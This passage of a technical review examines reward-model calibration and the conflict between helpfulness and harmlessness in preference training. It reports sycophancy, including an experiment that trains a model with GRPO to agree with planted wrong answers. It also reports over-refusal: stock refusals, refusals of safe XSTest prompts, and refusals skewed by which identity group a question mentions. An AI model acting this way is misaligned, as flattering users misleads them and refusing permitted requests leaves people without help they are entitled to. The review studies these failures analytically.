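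The averages do not support the paper's statement that ordinary PPO made calibration worse than supervised fine-tuning did. Llama's ECE fell, mainly because its accuracy rose. On school math with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence was about 98% before PPO and nearly 100% after. PPO damaged calibration most clearly when its prompts asked for confidence and the biased reward model scored the replies.

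The remedies made the policies less overconfident, but their stated confidence still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A standard measure of this is AUC, the probability that a correct answer comes with higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Llama's average AUC was 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.52 after PPO with confidence prompts, and 0.56 with either remedy.

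Leng and colleagues also added the PPO-M terms to DPO, which lowered Mistral's average ECE from 0.362 to 0.224. But further training on the same data with ordinary DPO alone lowered it to 0.283, so more than half the improvement came without the new terms.

Developers who have an answer key can reward accurate confidence directly. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards on three small models. Rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfidence, while rewards based on the Brier score produced well-calibrated models, apart from one case with many badly formatted answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies an obstacle to this training. If a model nearly always states the same confidence, reinforcement learning has few other values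 to reward. Before reinforcement learning, the paper's CalibSFT method fine-tunes the model on confidence targets derived from its repeated attempts, which improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

### Does sycophancy damage confidence?

Reward models often encourage sycophancy, which is agreement with a user who is wrong. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions where the model had ranked the correct answer first, adding a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a single direction from the models' activations did not fix this, because it also weakened agreement with users who were right.

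Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested whether such a reward damages a policy's confidence. Sahoo compared three versions of Qwen3-8B: the original, one fine-tuned on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers, and one trained with GRPO to be sycophantic. The GRPO reward was +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, with a bonus of up to 0.5 for words that express certainty. Training ran for 750 steps. The test measured the probabilities each model assigned to the option letters on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge.

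| Version | ECE | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 | 55.6% |
| Trivia fine-tuning | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 | 53.9% |
| Sycophantic GRPO | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 | 54.9% |

Despite its title, Sahoo's paper reports a null result. The sycophantic version's ECE was 0.006 higher than the original's (p = 0.38) and 0.005 higher than the trivia version's (p = 0.41). Sahoo acknowledges that neither difference is statistically significant and suggests longer training. After a correction fitted to 200 held-out questions, ECE was 0.042 for the sycophantic version, 0.060 for the original and 0.037 for the trivia version, so there is little sign of lasting damage.

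The experiment doesn't rule out an effect. Qwen3-8B resisted the planted answers in two of three prompts sampled before training, and GRPO may not have changed it much. The reward also scored written replies, while the test measured the probabilities of single letters. A policy could learn to sound certain and agree with users without much change in those probabilities.

### Averaging the weights from before and after

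Other models show a much larger change in letter probabilities. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared seven Gemma and Qwen models before and after post-training. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, ECE was between 0.02 and 0.07 for the pretrained models and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the post-trained ones. Accuracy changed by three points or less. Post-training included more than preference training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase in ECE RLHF or DPO caused.

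Their remedy is to average the two sets of weights:

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

This requires no training or labels, but the developer must have both sets of weights. The main results use a spherical version of the average, which performed almost identically. The table shows results for Gemma 3 12B. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and a higher ToxiGen score means less toxic output.

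| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | Hardest MATH problems | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 16.3% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 55.1% | 58.2 |
| 1 (after) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 55.8% | 86.4 |

At the halfway point, the model is more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either parent and has half the finished model's ECE. Hu and colleagues emphasise this combination, but the same model loses 30 points on IFEval, 13 on mathematics and half its ToxiGen score. Even at λ = 0.9, where instruction-following is nearly intact, most of the ToxiGen gain is lost. Llama 3.1 8B kept its MMLU-Pro accuracy at λ = 0.9 and its ECE fell from 0.191 to 0.064, but its IFEval score dropped from 73% to 39%.

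Hu and colleagues argue that averaging adds no new risk, since anyone can already download the pretrained model. That argument applies to misuse, but a developer who wants to replace a finished chatbot with the averaged model still has to accept more toxic output.

### Fine-tuning on questions with known answers

Xiao and colleagues correct a model's confidence by training it further after preference training. Their calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) uses 3,000 multiple-choice questions, with the correct letter as the target. A regularised version, RCFT, also trains on the text of the questions and adds a penalty for calibration error. It groups questions by the model's confidence and measures the accuracy in each group, and the penalty pulls the confidence towards that accuracy.

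| Policy | ECE and accuracy before | ECE with temperature scaling | ECE and accuracy with CFT | ECE and accuracy with RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tülu 8B | 0.195, 62% | 0.113 | 0.024, 64% | 0.090, 83% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142, 43% | 0.060 | 0.038, 45% | 0.047, 60% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156, 62% | 0.067 | 0.054, 66% | 0.099, 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201, 63% | 0.080 | 0.065, 65% | 0.098, 83% |

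CFT improved both measures and had little effect on preference scores, with AlpacaEval win rates changing by between -1.3 and +1.2 points. RCFT was far more accurate than CFT on new questions from its training datasets but no better on a separate science test, so its extra accuracy was specific to those datasets.

Xiao and colleagues explain the difference with a theoretical threshold, the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. Calibrating a model below this threshold need not reduce its accuracy, but above it, training has to trade accuracy against calibration. They place most preference-trained policies below the threshold, but nobody knows where it lies for a particular model.

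### From multiple choice to open answers

Most of these repairs concern the probability of an answer letter, but chatbot users usually get written answers. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) offers a way to measure calibration for written answers. The method samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and uses each group's share of the samples as the confidence in that answer. If seven of ten samples name Cyril Ramaphosa, the confidence in that answer is 0.7. The paper calls the resulting calibration error Sem-ECE.

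*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that nearly all pretrained models were well calibrated on this kind of measure when they answered directly, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. On mathematics, they became underconfident when they reasoned step by step before answering.

In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) retested CFT on the same four policies. Four of the five authors had helped develop CFT. They compared it with their new method, CALM, which spreads the model's predictions as widely as possible while still requiring the model to fit the training answers. For the multiple-choice test, they trained on general instructions. For the open test, they trained on one set of trivia questions and tested on another.

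| Policy | Multiple-choice ECE: uncorrected / CFT / CALM | Open-answer Sem-ECE: uncorrected / CFT / CALM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tülu 8B | 0.178 / 0.171 / 0.105 | 0.051 / 0.075 / 0.049 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 / 0.175 / 0.038 | 0.142 / 0.122 / 0.111 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 / 0.181 / 0.088 | 0.072 / 0.160 / 0.072 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 / 0.204 / 0.082 | 0.074 / 0.087 / 0.037 |

On open answers, calibration was worse with CFT than with no correction for three of the four policies, even when CFT's main setting was tuned for each policy. The average Sem-ECE was 0.111 with CFT, 0.085 without correction and 0.067 with CALM. Without correction, Vicuna had the lowest calibration error on multiple-choice questions but the highest on open ones, while Mistral had by far the highest on multiple-choice questions but was close to the average on open ones. Multiple-choice ECE is therefore a poor indicator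 of how overconfident a policy is in conversation.

CFT's original results may be fragile even on multiple choice. When Jin and colleagues trained and tested it on the same kind of multiple-choice questions, ECE was about 0.24 for all four policies, compared with 0.065 or less in the original paper. Accuracy was 2 to 12 points higher than in the original for all four, so heavier training may have pushed the policies past the point where accuracy and calibration improve together.

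CALM also has drawbacks. After training on general instructions, Mistral's multiple-choice accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%, and Llama lost an average of 5.8 points across five language benchmarks. But on the open trivia questions, CALM was at least as accurate as the uncorrected policies.

Tests of PPO-M and PPO-C on school mathematics provide some evidence for questions without answer options. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama's ECE on these problems fell from 0.257 under ordinary PPO to 0.191 with PPO-M and 0.155 with PPO-C, and accuracy rose by two to three points. But these problems have short answers that a program can check. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) trains on sampled answers directly, rewarding correct ones for agreeing with the other samples and incorrect ones for disagreeing. This method also requires knowing which answers are correct, and advice or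 a piece of writing may have no correct answer to check against.

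## Why do helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in a reward model?

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) give the example of a user's request about an email and two possible replies, one that gives the information and one that refuses. The reward model they trained on helpfulness comparisons scored the informative reply higher, but the one they trained on harmlessness comparisons scored the refusal higher, apparently because the request resembled a breach of privacy. A third model, trained on both kinds of comparison, favoured the informative reply but scored it lower than the helpfulness model did.

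All three models were trained on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. A policy usually trains on one score per answer, so a developer who wants it to be both helpful and harmless has to combine the two sets of judgements in that score.

### Anthropic's mixing experiments

Bai and colleagues measured the conflict in 2022 with reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They varied the share of harmlessness comparisons in the training data from none to all in steps of ten percentage points, keeping the total at 42,000 comparisons. Reward models trained only on helpfulness or only on harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other kind of comparison. A model that had learned nothing about harmlessness would rank half of the harmlessness pairs correctly, so the models trained only on helpfulness had learned a rule that fails on those pairs. A rule that favours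 the more informative reply, for example, will rank a plan for a bank robbery above a refusal.

Reward models trained on a mixture learned both kinds of judgement, and the exact proportions mattered less for larger models. Bai and colleagues also varied the weight $\lambda$ on harmlessness in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{helpfulness}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmlessness}}$$

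Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model but only 1.5% for the largest.

They suggest that a reward model may first identify the kind of request and then score the replies accordingly, and that larger models do this better. In another experiment, consistent with this idea, they measured how far a language model's activations on a prompt lay from its activations on typical helpfulness prompts. In the best case, this distance separated harmlessness prompts from helpfulness prompts with an AUC of about 0.85, without training on any harmful examples, and larger models separated them better. This shows that a large language model's activations contain the information needed to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, but not that a reward model uses it.

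Training a reward model on two tasks does not always make it worse at either. When Bai and colleagues mixed the conversation data with comparisons of summaries, large reward models did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone. Helpfulness and harmlessness also need not conflict in the training data, because the two sets of comparisons come from different conversations. A reward model that can tell harmful requests from other requests could fit most of both sets by favouring refusals for the harmful ones and answers for the rest.

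### Why policies learned stock refusals

Early in Anthropic's project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues compared one policy's reward scores with those of the replies in the human comparisons. The policy's scores on harmlessness prompts had reached the upper tail of the human data, where examples were scarce, while its scores on helpfulness prompts were still in the normal range. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

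Harmlessness is easier to optimise than helpfulness because one sentence, such as "I can't answer that", earns a good score on almost any harmful request. The policy only has to recognise the request, whereas it has to work out a helpful answer for each one. If a bare refusal already counts as the least harmful reply, collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't teach the policy a better response.

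A better reply to a harmful request might explain why the request is harmful and try to talk the user out of it, which Bai and colleagues call "hostage negotiation". Their red-teaming conversations continued from the more harmful reply at each turn, so the comparisons showed the reward model what to avoid but rarely included a sophisticated reply to a harmful request after the first turn. In early trials that asked for the less harmful reply instead, some crowdworkers found it confusing to provoke bad behaviour while rewarding good behaviour, and they often made labelling errors.

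Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 replies that the published harmlessness data marks as preferred. Their audit, *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, gives an idea of how rare good replies were.

| Preferred reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses for safety reasons, or explains the harm and gives advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: nonsense, a repeated question or a failure to understand | 44.5% |
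| Harmful, but less so than the alternative | 43.7% |

The researchers labelled each reply themselves, and only once, so the exact shares are uncertain. But in the audit, replies that showed no understanding of the question often won in the harmlessness data, though they would normally lose in the helpfulness data. A reward model trained on both has to score such replies highly on some prompts and poorly on others, a conflict that neither helpfulness nor harmlessness requires.

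### Fifty-four small reward models

More recently, Tanwar and Atanasova studied the conflict in more detail. They trained three sizes of SmolLM2 and three of GPT-2 on helpfulness, harmlessness or both, using three random seeds for each combination, which gave 54 reward models. They tested these models on 25 tasks from RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. The table shows average accuracy on six of the tasks. XSTest contains unsafe prompts and also safe ones that look unsafe, for example because they include the word "kill".

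| Task | Better reply | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | Refusal | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Offensive requests | Refusal | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | Refusal | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, safe prompts | Answer | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| AlpacaEval, easy pairs | Stronger answer | 87.4% | 17.8% | 88.4% |
| LLMBar, similar prompts | Answer that follows the instruction | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |

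The accuracies far below 50% replicate Anthropic's result on new tests. On safety tasks, reward models trained on both kinds of data mostly scored between the models trained on only one kind. On ordinary helpfulness tasks, they did about as well as the models trained only on helpfulness data.

The last row looks like an exception because harmlessness training gave better results on a helpfulness task, LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where the worse answer is superficially more helpful. Tanwar and Atanasova infer that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to misleading answers. But the harmlessness models also ranked the weaker answer first on 82% of the easy AlpacaEval pairs. A model that scores helpful-looking answers lower would produce both results without being any better at detecting whether an answer follows the instruction.

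To measure how much the mixed models kept of what the specialists learned, Tanwar and Atanasova define behavioural retention. With $C$ for the set of test items that a model gets right, it is

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{|C_{\text{mixed}} \cap (C_{\text{helpful}} \cup C_{\text{harmless}})|}{|C_{\text{helpful}} \cup C_{\text{harmless}}|}$$

If at least one specialist is right on 90 of 100 pairs, and the mixed model is right on 54 of those 90, retention is 0.6. Retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. It was highest on simple tasks, at 0.96 for the hard AlpacaEval pairs and 0.87 for offensive requests, but only 0.24 on the LLMBar task in the table.

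These averages are less informative than they look. A mixed model that guessed at random would have a retention of 0.5 on any task with two answers. When the specialists disagree on almost every pair, one specialist is nearly always right, so retention is close to the mixed model's accuracy. On dangerous requests, for instance, retention was 0.43 and accuracy was 42%.

Accuracy on Anthropic's own validation data measures the effect of mixing more clearly, and the effect depends on model size. The mixed version of the smallest SmolLM2, with 135 million parameters, was right on 64.4% of pairs, about six points below the average of its two specialists. The gap was four points at 360 million parameters and one point at 1.7 billion. GPT-2 did not follow this trend. Its largest version lost about six points, though its results varied widely between seeds.

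### Do the two goals compete for the same neurons?

Tanwar and Atanasova then found the 10% of neurons in each specialist reward model with the highest average activation on that model's own training data. About half of the neurons in the two lists combined appeared in both. Random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer had an overlap of 30%. This control accounts for which layers the neurons are in but not for how active they are in general. Both specialists started from the same pretrained model, so some shared neurons may respond to any conversation.

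The researchers then ablated the chosen neurons by setting their activations to zero. For the harmlessness specialists, this lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. For the helpfulness specialists, it lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that these neurons support one goal and suppress the other.

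A simpler explanation for the gains is that ablation just weakened the scores and made the ranking more random. On XSTest, the harmlessness specialists' accuracy fell from 99% to 71% on unsafe prompts and rose from 6% to 33% on safe ones. Both results moved towards 50%, as expected if the ranking became more random. The scores of preferred and rejected replies also clustered closer to zero after ablation. Weakening a model that is nearly always wrong on a task will raise its accuracy, even if none of the ablated neurons specifically suppresses the right answer.

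In the mixed models, the shared neurons mattered most.

| Neurons ablated in the mixed models | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 61.0% | 50.5% |
| Shared | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Harmlessness list only | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Helpfulness list only | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

Part of the difference comes from group size. The two lists are equally long, and half of all the neurons on them appear on both, so the shared group is twice as large as either of the others. The conflict is also not confined to shared neurons, since ablating those found only on the harmlessness list raised accuracy on XSTest's safe prompts by 6 points but lowered it on the unsafe ones by 5, a trade-off that the averages hide.

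Tanwar and Atanasova found more direct evidence using activation patching. They replaced the activations of the shared neurons in a mixed model with those from the helpfulness specialist and, in a separate run, with those from the harmlessness specialist. They scored each task +1 if both replacements moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions and 0 if neither had an effect. On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.50 for the shared neurons and +0.38 for randomly chosen ones. The specialists had therefore learned to use the same neurons in incompatible ways, and each specialist's activations pushed the mixed model towards the objective that specialist was trained on.

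On helpfulness tasks, the average was −0.04 for shared neurons and +0.09 for random ones, which is little evidence of conflict. The measure also doesn't account for the size of each change. All the models were trained on one dataset, and the largest has about a thirtieth of the parameters of Anthropic's largest reward model. The 2022 results suggest that larger models are better at separating the two kinds of request, so they may also rely less on the same neurons for both.

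### What mixed data do to calibration

Three studies offer evidence on whether mixed data make a reward model overconfident or underconfident, and their results seem at first to conflict. Bai and colleagues found slight underconfidence. Tanwar and Atanasova found that mixed models' scores were closer to zero than the specialists', even on items the mixed models ranked correctly. Zeng and colleagues, who mixed five datasets, report that ordinary training produces extreme scores.

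We would expect a reward model that can't reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones to give narrow score gaps. Suppose people prefer a refusal to an answer 90% of the time in the harmlessness data and 10% of the time in the helpfulness data, and the two datasets are equally large. A reward model that classifies every request correctly should score the refusal 2.2 higher than the answer for harmful requests and 2.2 lower for harmless ones. If it classifies only 80% of requests correctly, people prefer the refusal in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%, or 74%, of the pairs it classifies as harmful, so the best gap is about 1. If it can't distinguish the requests at all, the best gap is zero.

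In each case the predictions are calibrated over the whole mixture, despite the narrow gaps. So the scores that Tanwar and Atanasova observed don't show that mixing "weakens reward calibration", as they put it. Most of their mixed models were less accurate than the specialists, so they should have been less confident. Tanwar and Atanasova did not compare predicted probabilities with observed frequencies.

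The detailed results from Zeng and colleagues mostly fit this account. The table compares reward models trained on one dataset with those trained on an ordinary mixture of all five. "Wide gap" means the average score gap among correctly ranked pairs with unusually wide gaps.

| Base model and test data | Wide gap, one dataset | Wide gap, mixture | ECE, one dataset | ECE, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
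| Pythia-1.4B, helpfulness | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| Pythia-1.4B, harmlessness | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| Pythia-2.8B, helpfulness | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.019 | 0.015 |
| Pythia-2.8B, harmlessness | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| LLaMA2-7B, helpfulness | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| LLaMA2-7B, harmlessness | 1.07 | 1.21 | 0.023 | 0.039 |

Mixing narrowed the widest gaps in five of the six comparisons. The exception was the largest model on harmlessness data, which also had the highest ECE. Mixing raised the average ECE over all five test sets at every model size, from 0.036 to 0.054 for Pythia-1.4B and from 0.033 to 0.057 for LLaMA2-7B. But ECE counts errors in either direction, so these increases could reflect underconfidence as easily as overconfidence.

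Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from comparing different measures. Model size may explain the exception, since a larger model can sort requests better, which reduces the benefit of keeping its gaps narrow. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's mixed reward models were underconfident at up to 52 billion parameters. The number of datasets could also matter, since Zeng and colleagues mixed five and the other two studies used only Anthropic's data. No experiment has varied size and the number of datasets separately while recording whether the models were overconfident or underconfident.

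### Is the conflict in the goals or in the labels?

Some requests bring helpfulness and harmlessness into conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One reply refuses and mentions the legal risks, and the other is complete and well organised. The complete reply is more helpful if helpfulness means doing what the user asked, but the refusal is less harmful. Clearer instructions to labellers can't remove this conflict, so the developer has to decide which goal comes first.

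A good answer to a safe question that merely looks unsafe is both helpful and harmless. Yet the mixed reward models in Tanwar and Atanasova's tests were wrong on 36% of XSTest's safe prompts and 14% of its unsafe ones. Because the two goals don't conflict on the safe prompts, the errors there must come from the data or the limits of the model.

Chehbouni and colleagues found the same kind of error in policies. They trained three older language models with DPO, either on Anthropic's helpfulness data alone or on the full dataset, and counted refusals on XSTest.

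| Policy | Safe prompts refused: helpfulness data / full data | Unsafe prompts refused: helpfulness data / full data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% / 33.7% | 0.1% / 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% / 16.0% | 1.4% / 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% / 26.0% | 1.0% / 62.5% |

The refusal counts came from searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they probably include replies that apologised for not understanding the question. GPT-2 used the word "sorry" in 20% of its replies after training on the full data, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpfulness data alone. One would expect this difference if the policy had learned from the many failed replies that the harmlessness data marks as preferred.

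The refusals also depended on which group a question mentioned. Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness data, while "old" and "young" are more common in the helpfulness data. Among safe questions about discrimination, GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of those mentioning African Americans but only 20% of those mentioning older people. When Chehbouni and colleagues removed every comparison whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, GPT-2's refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 34% to 23%. But the filter also removed some useful examples, so GPT-2's refusals of unsafe prompts fell from 61% to 49%, and Pythia's refusals of safe prompts rose slightly.

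The instructions given to labellers also affect the conflict. Anthropic didn't define harm for its crowdworkers, who tried to provoke the model with anything from violent crime to a question about alphabet soup, and all these comparisons counted equally. Dai and colleagues found that labellers agreed with one another on 69.0% of comparisons when they judged helpfulness separately and 66.5% for safety, but only 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. An overall preference leaves each labeller to decide how much risk to accept for more helpfulness, and the labels used to train the reward model don't record that decision.

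In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) trained some policies on separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and others on a single combined label. The policies trained on separate labels beat their starting models on helpfulness in 87% to 88% of comparisons, against 81% to 84% for those trained on the combined label. On harmlessness, the ranges were 87% to 94% with separate labels and 86% to 89% with the combined label. But the training with separate labels also used a different algorithm, which treats safety as a constraint, so the labels may account for only part of the difference.

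## How can helpfulness and harmlessness be balanced in training?

Developers can score each answer with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then add the two scores. If one model's scores are twice as spread out as the other's, that model has twice the influence on the total, even when the scores are weighted equally.

Suppose a user asks how thieves get into locked cars. The policy could write detailed instructions, a general overview with advice on protecting a car, or a refusal. The table gives invented scores for the three answers.

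| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum | Sum with helpfulness doubled | Sum with harmlessness doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 3 | −2 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| Overview | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Refusal | −1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4 |

With the original scores, the overview ranks first. Doubling the helpfulness scores puts the instructions first, and doubling the harmlessness scores puts the refusal first, even though each reward model still ranks the responses in the same order. So scale affects even best-of-n sampling here, although it has no effect when there is only one reward model. Changing β doesn't fix this, because β applies to the total and doesn't change the balance between the two rewards.

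Calibration would put the helpfulness and harmlessness reward models on a common scale, since a one-point gap between two responses would mean a 73% preference for the higher-scoring one in either model. An overconfident harmlessness model exaggerates these gaps, so harmlessness counts for more than the developer intended when the scores are combined. The developer can correct this by rescaling the scores only if the exaggeration is the same on every prompt. Even with two calibrated models, the developer must still decide how much helpfulness to give up to avoid a given harm, because preference frequencies don't measure that.

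### The trade-off curve

Researchers often plot each policy as a point, with helpfulness on one axis and harmlessness on the other. Policies trained with different weights on these two qualities trace a curve, where a larger weight on harmlessness leads to safer but less helpful answers. A method shifts the curve if it improves one quality without reducing the other.

A new formula for combining the helpfulness and harmlessness scores can't shift the trade-off curve between them if the axes show average scores and training finds the true optimum. Mixing the outputs of two policies gives the average of their scores, and the mixture's KL divergence is no higher than the average of theirs. The set of achievable points within a given KL limit is therefore convex, so each point on its outer edge can be reached by maximizing some weighted sum of the two scores. A new formula can still help if it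 stops the policy from exploiting the reward models' errors, or if the goal is something other than high averages, such as having few answers that fail badly on either score. Otherwise, shifting the curve requires better reward models, better candidate answers or more computation per answer.

### A safety gate

Meta avoided adding the scores in *Llama 2* (2023), its report on an early family of open chat models. It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because a single model would have to tell adversarial prompts from safe ones as well as rank the answers. With $R_s$ for the safety score and $R_h$ for the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, the reward was

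$$R = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt carries a safety tag or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Meta then converted $R$ back to an unbounded score with the inverse of the logistic function and whitened the results.

If the car question has no safety tag, this rule ranks the overview first. The instructions have a safety score of $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.12, which is below the threshold, so they receive −2. The overview and the refusal pass and receive their helpfulness scores of 1 and −1. If the question has a safety tag, only safety counts, so the refusal ranks first.

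The scale of the safety scores still matters because they are compared with a fixed threshold of 0.15. If the safety model halved its raw scores, the instructions' safety score would rise to 0.27, above the threshold, and they would win with a helpfulness score of 3. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers scored below it.

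Meta also varied the amount of safety data in training from none to about 100,000 examples, while keeping the helpfulness data fixed at about 900,000 examples. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed level. However, both scores came from Meta's own reward models, and the averages did not show that the model also refused more harmless requests.

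### Requiring an answer to be good on both counts

A sum of raw scores lets a very good score on one quality make up for a bad score on the other. Wang and colleagues instead aim for answers that are good on both. They call an answer good on a quality if people would prefer it to a reference answer, which the Bradley–Terry model predicts with probability $\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$. If the two judgements are independent for a given prompt and answer, the probability that the answer is good on both is the product of the two probabilities. The logarithm of that product is the reward:

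$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r_{\text{help}} - r_{\text{help}}^{\text{ref}}\big) + \log \sigma\big(r_{\text{harm}} - r_{\text{harm}}^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

For example, suppose one answer has a 0.9 probability of beating the reference on each quality, while another has a probability of 0.45 on one and 0.99 on the other. Their raw scores have the same sum, so ordinary training favours neither. The products of their probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so with β at 1 the new reward raises the odds of the balanced answer over the other by a factor of 1.8.

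If both reference answers to the car question score 0, the instructions have an 11% chance of being good on both counts, the overview 53% and the refusal 25%. The overview still ranks first if either model's scores double. But this only partly protects against an overconfident reward model. The reward levels off at zero above the reference, but doubling a model's scores almost doubles the penalty for answers far below it, so an overconfident model keeps its extra influence over those answers.

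The references set the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, as weights otherwise would. Lowering the reference for one quality makes its reward level off sooner, so training focuses more on the other. In their main experiment, which used PPO on Anthropic's data, Wang and colleagues set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile of scores for the starting policy's answers to each prompt, and the harmlessness reference at the median. They needed a separate reference for each prompt because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. In a test on helpfulness alone, applying the log-sigmoid with the same reference on every prompt gave worse results than using the raw score.

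Wang and colleagues counted a policy's answer as a win if it beat the starting policy's median on both qualities. The log-sigmoid reward won more often than the best of nine weighted sums, both with PPO and with best-of-n sampling. The advantage appeared even in policies that had barely moved from their starting point. Those policies had little opportunity to exploit the reward models, so Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage there to the requirement that answers be good on both qualities. When the policies drifted further, the weighted sum's results deteriorated and the gap widened. In separate tests on each quality, the log-sigmoid reward also reduced the use of two shortcuts: formatting helpful answers as lists and telling users to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer.

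A larger reward model judged the combined results, but it was trained on the same comparisons as the two small models used in training, so it could detect errors specific to those models but not errors in the shared data. The definition of a win also matches the new reward's objective, so the result doesn't show that both average scores rose.

### A transformation from economics

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, start from the economic idea that each extra loaf of bread is worth less to someone who already has plenty. They choose a threshold $\tau$ for an acceptable score, make gains above it count for less, and penalise shortfalls more heavily. In their preferred version, with $b$ for the size of the penalty, a score $r$ becomes

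$$f(r) = \begin{cases} \ln(r - \tau + 1) & \text{if } r > \tau \\ b\,(r - \tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau \end{cases}$$

They applied this only to harmlessness, with $\tau = 0$ and $b = 2$, and added the unchanged helpfulness score. For the car question, the totals are −1 for the instructions, 1.7 for the overview and 0.3 for the refusal.

In the paper's experiment, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained on Anthropic's data, and a language model compared its answers with those of a policy trained on the plain sum. The table gives the win rate, excluding ties. The last two rows come from the paper's search over settings, some of which reduce the formula to adding a constant to every helpfulness score.

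| Change to the plain sum | Wins on harmlessness | Wins on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm above the threshold and doubled penalty below | 75% | 52% |
| Logarithm only | 88% | 7% |
| Doubled penalty only | 65% | 60% |
| 3 points added to every helpfulness score | 75% | 52% |
| 5 points added to every helpfulness score | 47% | 57% |

With the logarithm alone, the policy became evasive. It tied with the plain-sum policy on 82% of the harmlessness comparisons and lost nearly all the helpfulness comparisons that weren't ties. Maura-Rivero and colleagues conclude that the heavier penalty below the threshold matters more than the flattening above it.

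The last two rows undermine that reading. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, yet adding 3 points matched the full method's win rates and adding 5 points gave quite different ones. The constant may have disturbed the value function early in training, or the runs may differ by chance. Either way, the full method gained no more than adding 3 points did, which should have made no difference. The plain-sum policy was also a weak opponent. For example, when asked for beginner's tips on relaxation, it replied that it didn't understand.

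### A limit on harm

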